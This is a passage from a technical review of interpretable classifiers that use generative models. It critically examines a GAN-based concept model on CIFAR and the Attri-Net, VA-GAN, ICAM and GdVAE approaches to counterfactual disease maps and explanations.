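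The second step is doubtful. The program draws the noise without looking at the image, so the noise contains no information about what the image shows. The reconstruction loss even penalises using it. Let $\bar G(c)$ be the average of all the pictures that the generator would make from the same concept scores with different noise. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-G(c,n)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar G(c)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert G(c,n)-\bar G(c)\rVert^2$$

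The second part measures how much the picture varies with the noise. It is never negative, and is zero only if the generator ignores the noise. The paper doesn't discuss this problem, although it follows directly from the choice of loss.

The discriminator has the opposite effect. In the deer example, where the concept scores omit the direction the deer faces, suppose that one pixel is 1 when it faces left and 0 when it faces right, and that both are equally likely. A generator that always makes this pixel 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25. One that uses the noise to choose a direction is right half the time and off by 1 otherwise, so its average squared error is 0.5. The reconstruction loss therefore favours a grey blur, but the discriminator would recognise the blur as fake. Whether training produces the blur or a deer facing one way depends on the sizes of $\beta$ and $\delta$.

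The same example supports a better argument for the GAN than the one in the paper. If a concept score recorded which way the deer faces, the generator could draw a sharp deer facing the right way, with an error of zero. Without that score, an ordinary decoder draws the smear, with an error of 0.25. If a discriminator rules out the smear, the generator has to guess the direction instead, and the error is 0.5. The discriminator can thus double the reduction in error from storing such a detail in the concepts.

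This reward does not depend on the noise, because a generator without noise that drew every deer facing left would also be wrong half the time. So the conjecture about more informative concepts may be correct, but the improvement would come from the discriminator. Ten scores also cannot hold much of the information in a picture's 3,072 numbers. And concepts can become more informative about the picture without explaining the label any better. For example, knowing which way a deer faces does little to explain why the network called it a deer.

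Testing this would require at least a GAN without noise and an ordinary decoder with noise. Garg and colleagues tested neither, so they have no comparison to support their statement that noise improves image quality and adaptability. They did vary the amount of noise on CIFAR-10. With a conditional GAN and an 11-layer discriminator, accuracy averaged 91.40% with ten noise values and 91.42% with five. With a 19-layer discriminator, the averages were 91.58% and 91.47%. One would expect differences this small if the noise hardly mattered.

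### What the label changes

The conditional GAN also gives the generator the true label, so recording the class in the concepts no longer lowers the reconstruction loss. In the plain version, a concept score that indicates "deer" helps with reconstruction because pictures of deer tend to contain brown fur and grass.

Giving the generator the class label could be an advantage. With ten concepts for ten classes, the concept encoder can simply copy the class scores. Such a copy would not help reconstruction if the generator already had the label, so training would favour concepts for other properties, such as pose or background. These properties might have little to do with the class, but the fidelity loss limits this risk because it still requires the concepts to predict the class. This argument is based on the form of the loss, and the paper includes no experiment on it.

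In matched settings, concept accuracy was higher with the conditional GAN than with the plain one in five of six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and three of six on CIFAR-100. These published accuracies do not show that the concepts lost information about the class.

It is also unclear whether the discriminator receives the label, as it does in Mirza and Osindero's original design. Garg and colleagues say only that the generator incorporates the label. This matters less in their model because the reconstruction loss already compares each rebuilt image with its original.

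### Three ways to draw the noise

Garg and colleagues compare three schemes for filling the noise table, which has one row per image and one column per noise value.

- Direct Align Noise (DAN) draws the whole table at once.
- Iterative Concat Noise (ICN) draws one column, with one number per image, and joins such columns until the table is wide enough.
- Progressive Concat Noise (PCN) draws one row, with all the noise values for one image, and joins such rows until there is one for every image.

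If the program makes a fresh draw for each column or row, the three schemes are the same, because each fills the table with independent numbers from the same normal distribution and the order of filling makes no difference.

DAN, ICN and PCN differ only if the program draws noise once and copies it. For three images with two noise values each, DAN might give (0.3, −1.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (−0.5, 1.4). With copying, ICN would give (0.3, 0.3), (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.5), so each image would have only one random number. PCN would give (0.3, −1.1) to all three, so the noise could not make one image in the batch differ from another.

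The wording supports both readings. The paper says that ICN and PCN sample the noise "multiple times", which suggests fresh draws. But it also says that the joined vectors may not represent a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which would be a strange warning if the draws were independent and normal.

The results provide some indirect evidence. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, for every setting in the paper.

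| Dataset | GAN | Discriminator | Noise values | DAN | ICN | PCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | VGG-8 | 10 | 91.53 | 91.57 | 91.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | VGG-11 | 10 | 91.38 | 90.80 | 91.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional | VGG-8 | 10 | 91.55 | 91.44 | 91.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional | VGG-11 | 10 | 91.58 | 91.34 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional | VGG-11 | 5 | 91.36 | 91.44 | 91.47 |
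| CIFAR-10 | Conditional | VGG-19 | 10 | 91.52 | 91.76 | 91.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conditional | VGG-19 | 5 | 91.82 | 91.15 | 91.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | VGG-11 | 10 | 65.49 | 65.13 | 65.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | VGG-19 | 10 | 60.71 | 58.09 | 60.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | Conditional | VGG-11 | 10 | 65.37 | 65.15 | 65.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | Conditional | VGG-19 | 10 | 64.42 | 62.42 | 64.00 |

On CIFAR-100, DAN comes first, PCN second and ICN third in all four rows. If the schemes were identical, all four rows would have the same order only once in 216 times, so the program may well copy values in at least one scheme. On CIFAR-10 the best scheme varies, with DAN best in two rows, ICN in two and PCN in three. Garg and colleagues suggest that different schemes suit different networks, but chance would explain the CIFAR-10 rows just as well. Their conclusion that DAN performs best applies only to accuracy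 on CIFAR-100.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Garg and colleagues trained each model five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Their comparison uses the best setting on each dataset. All figures are in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Self-explaining network | 84.50 | 84.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sarkar and colleagues | 91.68 | 90.86 |
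| CIFAR-10 | Conditional GAN, VGG-19, 5 noise values | 91.82 | 90.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-explaining network | 36.57 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | Sarkar and colleagues | 64.46 | 44.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain GAN, VGG-11, 10 noise values | 65.49 | 45.05 |

The lead in accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.14 percentage points, or 14 of the 10,000 test images. The paper has no error bars, so a reader cannot tell how much the five runs differed.

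The paper does report 21 averages for CIFAR-10, though, and only two of them are above 91.68%. The mean of all 21 is 91.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. If the settings made no difference and the averages varied only by chance, one would expect the best of 21 to reach about 91.86%, and the actual best was 91.82%. The paper describes training and test images but no separate set for choosing between settings, so the authors probably chose the best setting by its accuracy on the test images, which favours lucky results. The lead on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence that the GAN helps.

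Garg and colleagues also write that they reran the baseline, the earlier model, with its original code and settings so that differences in hardware would not affect the comparison. But their CIFAR-10 figures for it, 91.68% and 90.86%, match to the second decimal those that Sarkar and colleagues published. Two averages, each over five new runs, would hardly ever both match so closely. It seems more likely that they copied the published figures, in which case the comparison does not control for hardware or training details.

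The choice of backbone could also explain a gap this small. Sarkar and colleagues obtained 91.82%, the same as the best GAN model, by using a 34-layer ResNet instead of an 18-layer one and keeping the ordinary decoder. Garg and colleagues say that their backbone is a ResNet like the baseline's, but they don't say how many layers it has. Confusingly, they also list ResNet among the deeper classifiers they plan to try.

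Concept accuracy, which matters more for the explanation, fell. The best model reached 90.23%, compared with 90.86% for the baseline, and the average over all 21 settings was about one point below the baseline. The only possible exception is the plain GAN with an 11-layer discriminator, which has a concept accuracy of 90.04% in the paper's main table but 90.94% in its table of noise schemes. The main table lists this result under ICN, although it belongs to PCN. The lower figure is more plausible, since every other setting falls between 89.37% and 90.23%.

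Still, the slight drop in concept accuracy could mean that the concepts became less like classes, rather than worse. A concept encoder that copies the class scores would have higher concept accuracy than one that finds colours and body parts. One would have to examine the concepts themselves to find out.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-100

The evidence for the GAN is stronger on CIFAR-100. With an 11-layer discriminator, all six settings beat the baseline by 0.67 to 1.03 points, so the lead cannot be explained by picking the best setting. However, the baseline is again a single average without error bars.

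But this is the accuracy of the output layer, which does not use the concepts. The improvement suggests that the additional training task helped the backbone learn a better representation, as such tasks sometimes do. Garg and colleagues rank their models by accuracy first and concept accuracy second, so the settings they highlight may not produce the most useful concepts.

In the paper's highlighted model, concept accuracy rose by 0.40 points, from 44.65% to 45.05%. The paper claims that its method "consistently" beats the baseline on this measure, but four of the twelve settings fall below it, the lowest being 41.69% for a conditional GAN with ICN noise. The paper gives 45.36% as the best concept accuracy, but its table of noise schemes lists 46.19% for a plain GAN with a 19-layer discriminator and PCN noise. That model's accuracy was only 60.02%.

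The paper relates the gain in concept accuracy to the "scale" of the dataset, but CIFAR-100 isn't larger than CIFAR-10. Both have 60,000 images of the same size, and CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes.

The figure of 36.57% for the self-explaining network is hard to trace. Garg and colleagues attribute it to Sarkar and colleagues, whose final paper has no results for CIFAR-100. The early draft does have CIFAR-100 results, but in it a self-explaining network with a variational autoencoder reached 52.8%. Adding extra tasks, such as recognising how far an image had been rotated, raised this to 58.7%. The GAN model is still more accurate, but by a much smaller margin than in the table.

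### Deeper discriminators and training time

Garg and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results contradict the general trend they see towards better results with deeper discriminators. Going from 11 to 19 layers lowered accuracy in all six matched comparisons. For the plain GAN with DAN noise, it fell from 65.49% to 60.71%, below the baseline's 64.46%. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised accuracy in three comparisons and lowered it in three. The largest gains were 0.46 points, with five noise values and DAN, and 0.42 points, with ten noise values and ICN. A conditional GAN with DAN noise and ten noise values scored 91.55%, 91.58% and 91.52% with 8, 11 and 19 layers.

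The paper does not explain the drop of almost four points on CIFAR-100. The size of the drop suggests that gradients from the deeper discriminator reached the backbone and interfered with classification. A vanishing gradient alone is a less likely cause. Under the original GAN loss, a discriminator that confidently detects every fake can leave the generator with almost no gradient, but the backbone would then learn mostly from the other loss terms, and accuracy should stay near the baseline's. If the discriminator's gradients did interfere, a smaller $\delta$ might have prevented the drop, but the paper reports no experiments with different loss weights.

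Conditioning the GAN on the label helped when the discriminator had 19 layers, the setting in which the plain GAN did badly. There, the conditional GAN was between 3.7 and 4.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the plain one, though still slightly below the baseline. With an 11-layer discriminator, the two were within 0.3 points of each other under every noise scheme. The "notable improvements" that Garg and colleagues attribute to conditioning therefore appear only with the 19-layer discriminator.

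Training with the GAN takes 1.4 times as long as training with an ordinary decoder. "Ante-Hoc Explainable Models Built with Generative Adversarial Networks" describes this as still considerably more efficient than a self-explaining network. Sarkar and colleagues earlier estimated that their own model, which has the ordinary decoder, needs about 60% of the self-explaining network's training time, so the GAN version would need about 84%.

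### What the concepts look like

To show what a concept stands for, Garg and colleagues display the five images on which it scores highest compared with the other concepts, and name what they see. For one CIFAR-10 model, the images for one concept show antlers, and those for another show white objects, including ships and cars. For a CIFAR-100 model, they point out a concept for the colour pink and one for objects in the ocean.

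The appendix to the paper's first version has pictures from four more models. Garg and colleagues identify the concepts of grey, frog skin, antlers (again) and leg shape on CIFAR-10, and bottle shape, lawn-mowers, a wolf's face and wheels on CIFAR-100.

Six of these twelve concepts each fit only one class. Deer are the only animals with antlers in CIFAR-10, frogs are the only ones with frog skin, and bottle, lawn-mower and wolf are all classes in CIFAR-100. We cannot tell from the pictures alone whether the network detects antlers or has a second score for "deer", because the images with the highest deer scores might well be the ones with clear antlers.

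White, grey, pink, wheels and legs are more interesting because several classes share them. On CIFAR-10, the earlier model's concepts mostly matched single classes, so a concept that covers both white ships and white cars could be an improvement. But the paper names only two concepts for each model and doesn't show pictures from the earlier model next to those from the new one. A fair comparison would count how many of each model's concepts are shared between classes.

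The first version says the GAN helps capture "richer concepts" and refers readers to the figures for confirmation. The second version omits that sentence. The first version also presents the CIFAR-100 pictures in its main text as coming from the best model. They actually come from a conditional GAN with a 19-layer discriminator, and this model's accuracy of 64.42% is just below the baseline's. The second version no longer calls this model the best.

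A concept name based on five pictures is only a guess, and Garg and colleagues could have tested it in several ways. They do not report fidelity, which was measured for the earlier model. Their accuracies on CIFAR-100 imply that the two classifiers disagree on at least a fifth of the test images. They also did not repeat the test in which Sarkar and colleagues set the strongest concept scores to zero. No one outside the team judged the concepts, whereas 72 participants judged concepts in the later study by De Santis and colleagues.

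Concept accuracy measures only how well the concepts predict the class, although Garg and colleagues suggest in their second version that it indirectly measures how meaningful the concepts are. Ten numbers that no person could interpret would score as well as "antlers" and "white" if they predicted the class equally well.

The paper uses the generator only during training, but it could also have been used for a further test of the concept names. One could raise the score of the supposed antler concept, keep the other scores and the noise fixed, and see whether antlers appear in the generated picture. If the whole animal became more deer-like instead, "deer" would be the better name.

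No one appears to have published a reproduction of the model by 2026, and the authors' plans to try Vision Transformers and study the noise further do not seem to have led to a second paper. The closest follow-up is *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024), which lists the model as one of its starting points but uses a pretrained generator because GANs are hard to train jointly with a classifier.

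## Classifying from generated counterfactual maps

Attri-Net's generator, unlike that of Garg and colleagues, runs for every prediction, and the final classifier receives only the generator's output. The design builds on a method that mapped the effects of a disease but did not classify images.

### Mapping a disease that is already known

Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, wanted to show everything that Alzheimer's disease had changed in one patient's brain scan. The usual approach, making a saliency map for a trained classifier, can miss some of these changes because a classifier needs only enough evidence to decide. If one of two lesions in a scan is enough for the diagnosis, training gives the classifier little reason to use the other, and the map will leave out a lesion the classifier doesn't use.

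They demonstrated the problem on 10,000 synthetic images of blurred noise. Half represented patients and had a square in the centre and a second square at either the lower right or the upper left. The central square is enough to identify a patient, and maps made from a classifier's gradients tended to show only that square.

Their own method, VA-GAN, has no classifier. A generator $M$ takes a patient's image $x$ and outputs a map of the same size. Adding the map to the image should produce a picture that looks as if it came from the baseline group, for example healthy people. Training solves

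$$\min_M \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{baseline}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{patients}}[D(x+M(x))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{patients}}\lVert M(x)\rVert_1$$

The critic $D$ comes from the Wasserstein GAN and learns to give real baseline images higher scores than altered patient images. The last term adds up the absolute values in the map, so it penalises every change. Without it, the generator could turn the patient's image into an image of another person's brain.

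On the synthetic images, the average correlation between the map and the true squares was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best classifier-based method reached 0.48. Baumgartner and colleagues also tried to find an additive map without a GAN, by training a classifier and searching for a small, smooth map that would lower its predicted probability of disease. The correlation was only 0.06, because the maps just traced the edges of the squares. Small changes can lower the predicted probability without making the image look healthy, whereas a critic would learn to identify such images as fakes.

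In the test on real scans, the baseline group had mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline that sometimes leads to Alzheimer's. Fifty people in the test set had scans from before and after they developed Alzheimer's, and subtracting one scan from the other showed what had changed. VA-GAN's maps had a correlation of 0.27 with these changes, compared with 0.13 for the best other method. Both figures are low, partly because the observed changes also include scanner noise and ordinary ageing.

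VA-GAN requires a diagnosis in advance. Its generator trains only on patients' images, so training doesn't determine what it will do to a scan without the disease. The map can therefore illustrate a diagnosis that a doctor or another program has made, but it can't produce one.

### From the map to a prediction

Sun, Woerner and colleagues, including Baumgartner, turned the idea into a classifier, Attri-Net, in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023). The model detects five findings in chest X-rays, several of which can appear in the same X-ray. Sun, Woerner and colleagues extended the model and tested it more thoroughly in *Attri-Net* (2024).

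To check an X-ray $x$ for disease $c$, the program gives the generator the image, scaled to 320 by 320 pixels, and a task code that specifies the disease. A small network converts the code into settings for layers throughout the generator. This lets one generator produce a different map $M_c(x)$ for each disease, but it must run five times per X-ray. Sun and colleagues first tried producing all the maps in one run, but those maps did not separate the diseases well.

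The counterfactual image is $x + M_c(x)$, and a discriminator compares it with real X-rays that lack disease $c$. The discriminator also receives the task code, so a single network replaces five separate ones.

Two changes remove the need to know the diagnosis. The generator now trains on X-rays with and without the disease, and the sparsity penalty is twice as high for those without:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y_c=0}\lVert M_c(x)\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y_c=1}\lVert M_c(x)\rVert_1$$

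Here $y_c$ is 1 if the X-ray shows the disease and 0 if it doesn't. To keep the penalty low, the generator has to change diseased X-rays and leave the others nearly untouched, so it has to recognise the disease. Most of the diagnosis therefore happens in the generator, which is a deep network that nobody can interpret.

The final classifier is much simpler. The program divides the map into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and averages each block, which leaves a grid of 10 by 10 numbers. A logistic regression turns these 100 numbers into a probability:

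$$p(y_c=1\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i,j} w^{(c)}_{ij}\,m_{ij}\Big), \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the average of a block and $w^{(c)}_{ij}$ its weight for the disease. The classification error also trains the generator, which encourages maps that a weighted sum can tell apart.

Suppose the map had only four blocks and the disease were cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heart is bright on an X-ray, so removing the disease from the image means darkening the places where the heart extends too far. The numbers below are invented.

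| Block | Weight | Map value, patient | Contribution | Map value, healthy person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the heart | −6 | −0.30 | 1.80 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| Right edge of the heart | −5 | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Upper lung | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shoulder | 2 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 2.80 | | 0.18 |

The patient's sum of 2.80 gives a probability of 0.94, and the healthy person's sum of 0.18 gives 0.54. The healthy person's probability looks high because the published formula has no constant term, so even a blank map gives 0.5. Sun and colleagues use validation images to choose a separate decision threshold for each disease. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 would classify both people correctly.

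Averaging is linear, so multiplying a pixel's map value by the weight of its block gives that pixel's contribution. The total of these contributions, divided by 1,024 (the number of pixels in a block), exactly equals the sum in the formula. This weighted map is the explanation for a single X-ray.

The full weighted map accounts for the last step exactly, but the map shown to users may not, because it keeps only the positive contributions. Suppose the generator moves an edge by darkening half of a block by 0.2 and brightening the other half by 0.2. The block's average change is zero, so it has no effect on the prediction. With a weight of −6, the displayed map would still mark the darkened half as evidence of cardiomegaly, because it omits the brightened half that cancels it.

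The maps can also show more than the disease, because the discriminator compares whole collections of images and diseases often occur together. Suppose 40% of X-rays with cardiomegaly also show oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 10% of those without cardiomegaly. If the generator corrected only the heart, 40% of its fakes would still show oedema, and the discriminator could use this surplus to recognise them. The adversarial loss therefore rewards removing some of the oedema too, although the sparsity penalty discourages it. In 2023, Sun and colleagues found fairly strong values outside the areas that doctors had marked, and suggested that these might be effects correlated with the disease.

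### Class centres and doctors' boxes

For each disease, Attri-Net also learns two typical maps, called class centres, one for X-rays with the disease and one for X-rays without it. Each centre is the same size as an X-ray. During training, each centre moves towards the maps of its group, and a centre loss pulls each map slightly towards its centre.

Together with the classifier's weights, the centres form a global explanation. Because the classifier's sum is linear, a block's contribution in the positive centre is roughly its average contribution across patients with the disease. This explanation helps find systematic errors, and Sun and colleagues used it to detect text that they had planted in the training images. But an average can hide differences between patients. If a disease affects the left lung in half of them and the right lung in the other half, the centre shows both lungs at half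 strength.

Because the prediction depends on the map, constraining the map also constrains the prediction. The 2024 version uses this to bring in doctors' knowledge through a guidance loss:

$$L_{\text{guid}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{\text{pixels in the mask}} |M_c(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all pixels}} |M_c(x)|}$$

The mask marks where the disease is. If 40% of the map's total lies inside it, the loss is 0.6.

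Doctors have drawn boxes around the findings for every image in the VinDr-CXR collection, but for only 880 of the 108,948 images in ChestX-ray8. For images without a box, Sun and colleagues use an approximate mask, the combined area of the boxes that doctors drew for the same disease in other patients. This works because organs are in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray. ChestX-ray8 has no boxes for two of the five diseases, so the mask for those two is a 300-by-300-pixel square, which covers 88% of the image and hardly constrains the map.

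### Accuracy

The accuracy measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Sun and colleagues compared Attri-Net with ResNet-50, an ordinary 50-layer network, and with a B-cos network, which computes its prediction as a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image. The B-cos layers are designed so that these weights match the relevant patterns in the image, and the weighted pixels can be displayed as an explanation.

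| Model | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.866 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
| Attri-Net | 0.873 | 0.779 | 0.789 |
| Attri-Net, approximate masks | 0.848 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Attri-Net, a doctor's box for every image | not available | not available | 0.782 |

On CheXpert and ChestX-ray8, Attri-Net and ResNet-50 differ by at most 0.002, so basing every prediction solely on 100 averaged numbers seems to reduce performance very little. On VinDr-CXR, Attri-Net scores higher than ResNet-50 but well below the B-cos network. The table gives one value per model without error bars, so small differences could be due to chance. ResNet-50 is also a modest baseline on CheXpert, where the best published model that Sun and colleagues list scores 0.930.

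Attri-Net's scores depend heavily on the choice of test images. In 2023, Sun and colleagues divided the data themselves because they did not have the official test sets for all three collections. Attri-Net scored 0.941 on VinDr-CXR that year but 0.789 on the official test set in 2024, a drop they attribute mainly to harder test images. On CheXpert, Attri-Net was about 0.03 behind ResNet-50 in 2023 and almost level with it in 2024.

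Guidance lowered AUC on all three collections, most on CheXpert (from 0.873 to 0.848). Sun and colleagues suggest that the unguided model used features unrelated to the disease, which guidance then ruled out. The approximate masks may also have excluded real signs of disease in unusual places. On VinDr-CXR, exact boxes reduced accuracy less than approximate masks did, which fits this second explanation, but the difference is only 0.009.

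### Two tests of the maps

Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the explanations in two ways. To measure class sensitivity, they arranged the explanations of four X-rays in a grid, where only one of the X-rays showed the disease. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the diseased X-ray. It is 0.25 if all four explanations look the same, and 1 if the explanations of the other three X-rays are blank. They used up to 200 grids per disease, made from the X-rays that the model classified most confidently.

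Disease sensitivity is the share of the attribution that falls inside the area that a doctor marked.

The post-hoc methods in the comparison explain the ResNet-50. Besides Grad-CAM, they include SHAP, which uses altered copies of the image to estimate each region's effect on the prediction, and Gifsplanation, which generates counterfactuals with an autoencoder.

| Explanation | Class sensitivity: CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR | Disease sensitivity: CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
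|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.192 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| SHAP | 0.351 | 0.434 | 0.306 | 0.219 | 0.278 | 0.067 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.300 | 0.688 | 0.317 | 0.191 | 0.178 | 0.052 |
| B-cos | 0.266 | 0.276 | 0.240 | 0.259 | 0.235 | 0.089 |
| B-cos, guided | 0.271 | 0.322 | 0.240 | 0.279 | 0.247 | 0.075 |
| Attri-Net | 0.684 | 0.951 | 0.862 | 0.207 | 0.158 | 0.075 |
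| Attri-Net, approximate masks | 0.622 | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0.400 | 0.327 | 0.156 |

Attri-Net clearly has the best class sensitivity, but this measure favours it. Its sparsity penalty trains the generator to produce blank maps for X-rays without the disease, and such maps improve the class sensitivity result. None of the other methods in the table has such a training objective. A gradient map, for instance, shows how small changes to the X-ray would affect the classifier's score, and the effect can be just as strong for a healthy person's X-ray. A gradient map may therefore show these effects correctly and still have a class sensitivity of only 0.25.

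Choosing the most confident examples adds to the advantage. Attri-Net's confidence depends on the size of the changes in its map, so these changes tend to be large for confident positives and small for confident negatives. High class sensitivity therefore partly reflects how well the model classifies these examples. The measure also does not account for where the attribution falls. A model that put one bright dot in the corner of the map for every diseased X-ray, and left the other maps blank, would get a perfect score.

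Still, a blank map for a healthy person is useful. A doctor learns little from strong highlights for a disease the model has ruled out. In Attri-Net, the blank map is also the reason for the low score. The result therefore reflects an advantage of the design, though it doesn't show that the highlighted regions are correct.

The lead was also much smaller in 2023, when Sun and colleagues reported 0.488 for Attri-Net and 0.475 for SHAP on CheXpert, and 0.616 for Attri-Net and 0.582 for Gifsplanation on ChestX-ray8. The 2024 paper used different test images and a different way of computing the explanation from the map, so the improvement may not mean that the generator got better.

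Disease sensitivity does measure location, and the unguided model does not score highest on it. On CheXpert it scores 0.207, below SHAP (0.219) and the B-cos network (0.259), and on ChestX-ray8 it ranks fifth of the seven unguided methods. The guided model has the highest average on every dataset, including when compared with the guided B-cos network. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that their explanations beat all baselines on both measures is therefore true only of the guided model.

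Scores on this measure depend heavily on the size of the marked box. A map that highlighted every pixel equally would score the fraction of the image that the box covers. This probably explains much of the difference between diseases on ChestX-ray8, where the unguided model scores 0.343 for cardiomegaly, which takes up a large area, and 0.047 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

It is unclear whether guidance teaches the model to find the disease in a particular patient or only where the disease usually is. On ChestX-ray8, guidance from the few available boxes alone raised disease sensitivity from 0.158 to 0.201. Approximate masks alone raised it to 0.313, and combining the two raised it to 0.327. Most of the gain therefore came from the approximate masks, which contain no information about the individual patient. The comparison doesn't include a control that scores the mask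 itself as the explanation, which would show how well the usual location alone predicts where the disease is.

On VinDr-CXR, where every image has its own boxes, full guidance reached 0.204, compared with 0.156 for approximate masks, so patient-specific information helps. The gain came from aortic enlargement, cardiomegaly and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Approximate masks did slightly better for pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening.

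A low score doesn't necessarily make an explanation wrong, either. If the model uses something outside the box, a correct explanation has to show it. Guidance raises the score by changing what the model uses.

### What the discriminator adds

Sun and colleagues trained versions of Attri-Net on ChestX-ray8, starting with the classification loss alone and adding one loss at a time.

| Losses | AUC | Class sensitivity | Disease sensitivity |
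|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.200 |
| + adversarial | 0.765 | 0.665 | 0.211 |
| + sparsity | 0.778 | 0.954 | 0.178 |
| + class centres | 0.779 | 0.951 | 0.158 |
| + guidance | 0.774 | 0.965 | 0.327 |

The sparsity penalty raised class sensitivity by 0.289 while disease sensitivity fell, which supports the suspicion that class sensitivity mainly measures how blank the healthy maps are. In a similar experiment on VinDr-CXR in the 2023 paper, the same penalty raised class sensitivity from 0.160 to 0.526.

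The adversarial loss had a less clear effect on the metrics. It increased AUC and disease sensitivity by only about 0.01 each on ChestX-ray8. Class sensitivity also rose there but fell from 0.252 to 0.160 on VinDr-CXR. The main evidence for the discriminator is visual. With this loss, the maps in Sun and colleagues' examples start to focus on plausible regions and become easy to understand.

The adversarial loss also has a role in the design, because without it nothing requires $x + M_c(x)$ to look like an X-ray. The map would be a hidden layer with the dimensions of an image, and the generator could signal cardiomegaly by darkening an arbitrary block. With the discriminator, the map is meant to show the change that would make this X-ray look free of the disease. How well the trained model achieves this depends on how realistic the counterfactuals are, which neither of the two measures covers.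 It would also help to test the complete model without the adversarial loss, since the experiment adds this loss only at the start, before the sparsity penalty.

### Classifying from the code behind the image

*ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) had earlier combined classification with generated disease maps, but in a different order. It splits each brain scan into two codes. The content code should describe what all the scans have in common, such as the general shape and folds of the brain, and the attribute code should contain everything that distinguishes the classes. A discriminator learns to predict the class from the content code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. A single layer predicts the class from the attribute code, and a generator rebuilds the scan from both codes.

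To explain a prediction, ICAM draws random attribute codes until the classifier assigns one to the opposite class. The generator combines this code with the patient's content code, and subtracting the original scan from the result gives the map. Like Attri-Net, ICAM doesn't need the diagnosis in advance. Repeating the draw gives many maps for the same patient, and their mean and variance show which effects are consistent.

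On Alzheimer's scans, ICAM's maps correlated at 0.683 with the observed changes, compared with 0.653 for VA-GAN and at most 0.461 for the post-hoc methods. The lead over VA-GAN is small relative to the standard deviations across patients, which were 0.097 and 0.142. These figures are not comparable with the 0.27 that Baumgartner and colleagues reported for VA-GAN, because Bass and colleagues ignored the signs of the map values and used a different selection of scans.

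ICAM distinguished the brains of people aged 45 to 60 from those of people aged 70 to 80 with 94.3% accuracy. Bass and colleagues didn't compare it with an ordinary classifier, so it is unclear whether generating explanations lowers its accuracy. A follow-up, *ICAM-reg* (2021), added prediction of continuous values, on the grounds that most diseases vary by degree.

ICAM predicts the class from the attribute code, without using the map. Damaging the generator after training would therefore ruin the maps but leave every label unchanged, whereas in Attri-Net the predictions would fail too. ICAM's maps can also show differences unrelated to the change of class, because the random code can differ from the patient's own in other ways.

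In their review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) count generative models that explain by altering the input as intrinsic, meaning interpretable by design, whether or not the prediction depends on the altered image. They consider such models better at capturing the features that distinguish classes, but say they are harder to train and need more computing power. Two of the review's authors, da Silva and Robinson, had also worked on ICAM.

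A counterfactual does not require a GAN, or any search, if the classifier is simple enough. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, use a variational autoencoder that compresses an image into a code $z$. Each class has a prototype, the average code for that class, and the model compares the image's code with the prototypes. For two classes, this comes down to a linear score, $f(z) = w^\top z + b$, whose sign decides the class. The nearest code with any desired score $\delta$ is then

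$$z' = z + \frac{\delta - f(z)}{w^\top w}\,w$$

For example, let $w = (2, 1)$, $b = -1$ and $z = (2, 2)$. The score is 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. To reach the class boundary, where the score is 0, the formula subtracts $w$ once and gives $z' = (0, 1)$, which has a score of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The decoder turns the new code into a picture. A user can thus ask what a face would have to look like for the model to be 95% sure that it is smiling.

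On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for a similar model with a separate black-box classifier. On the easier task of recognising gender in photographs of faces, it roughly matched the black box.

The formula is exact for codes but not for pictures, because the encoder may give a counterfactual picture a slightly different code from the one that produced it. Training includes a loss to reduce this mismatch. Haselhoff and colleagues requested probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95 and compared them with the model's predictions for the resulting pictures. The correlation was 0.95 for handwritten digits and 0.81 for smiling faces. A post-hoc method that trains a GAN to make counterfactuals reached 0.94 on the faces, though its pictures were less realistic by the usual measure.

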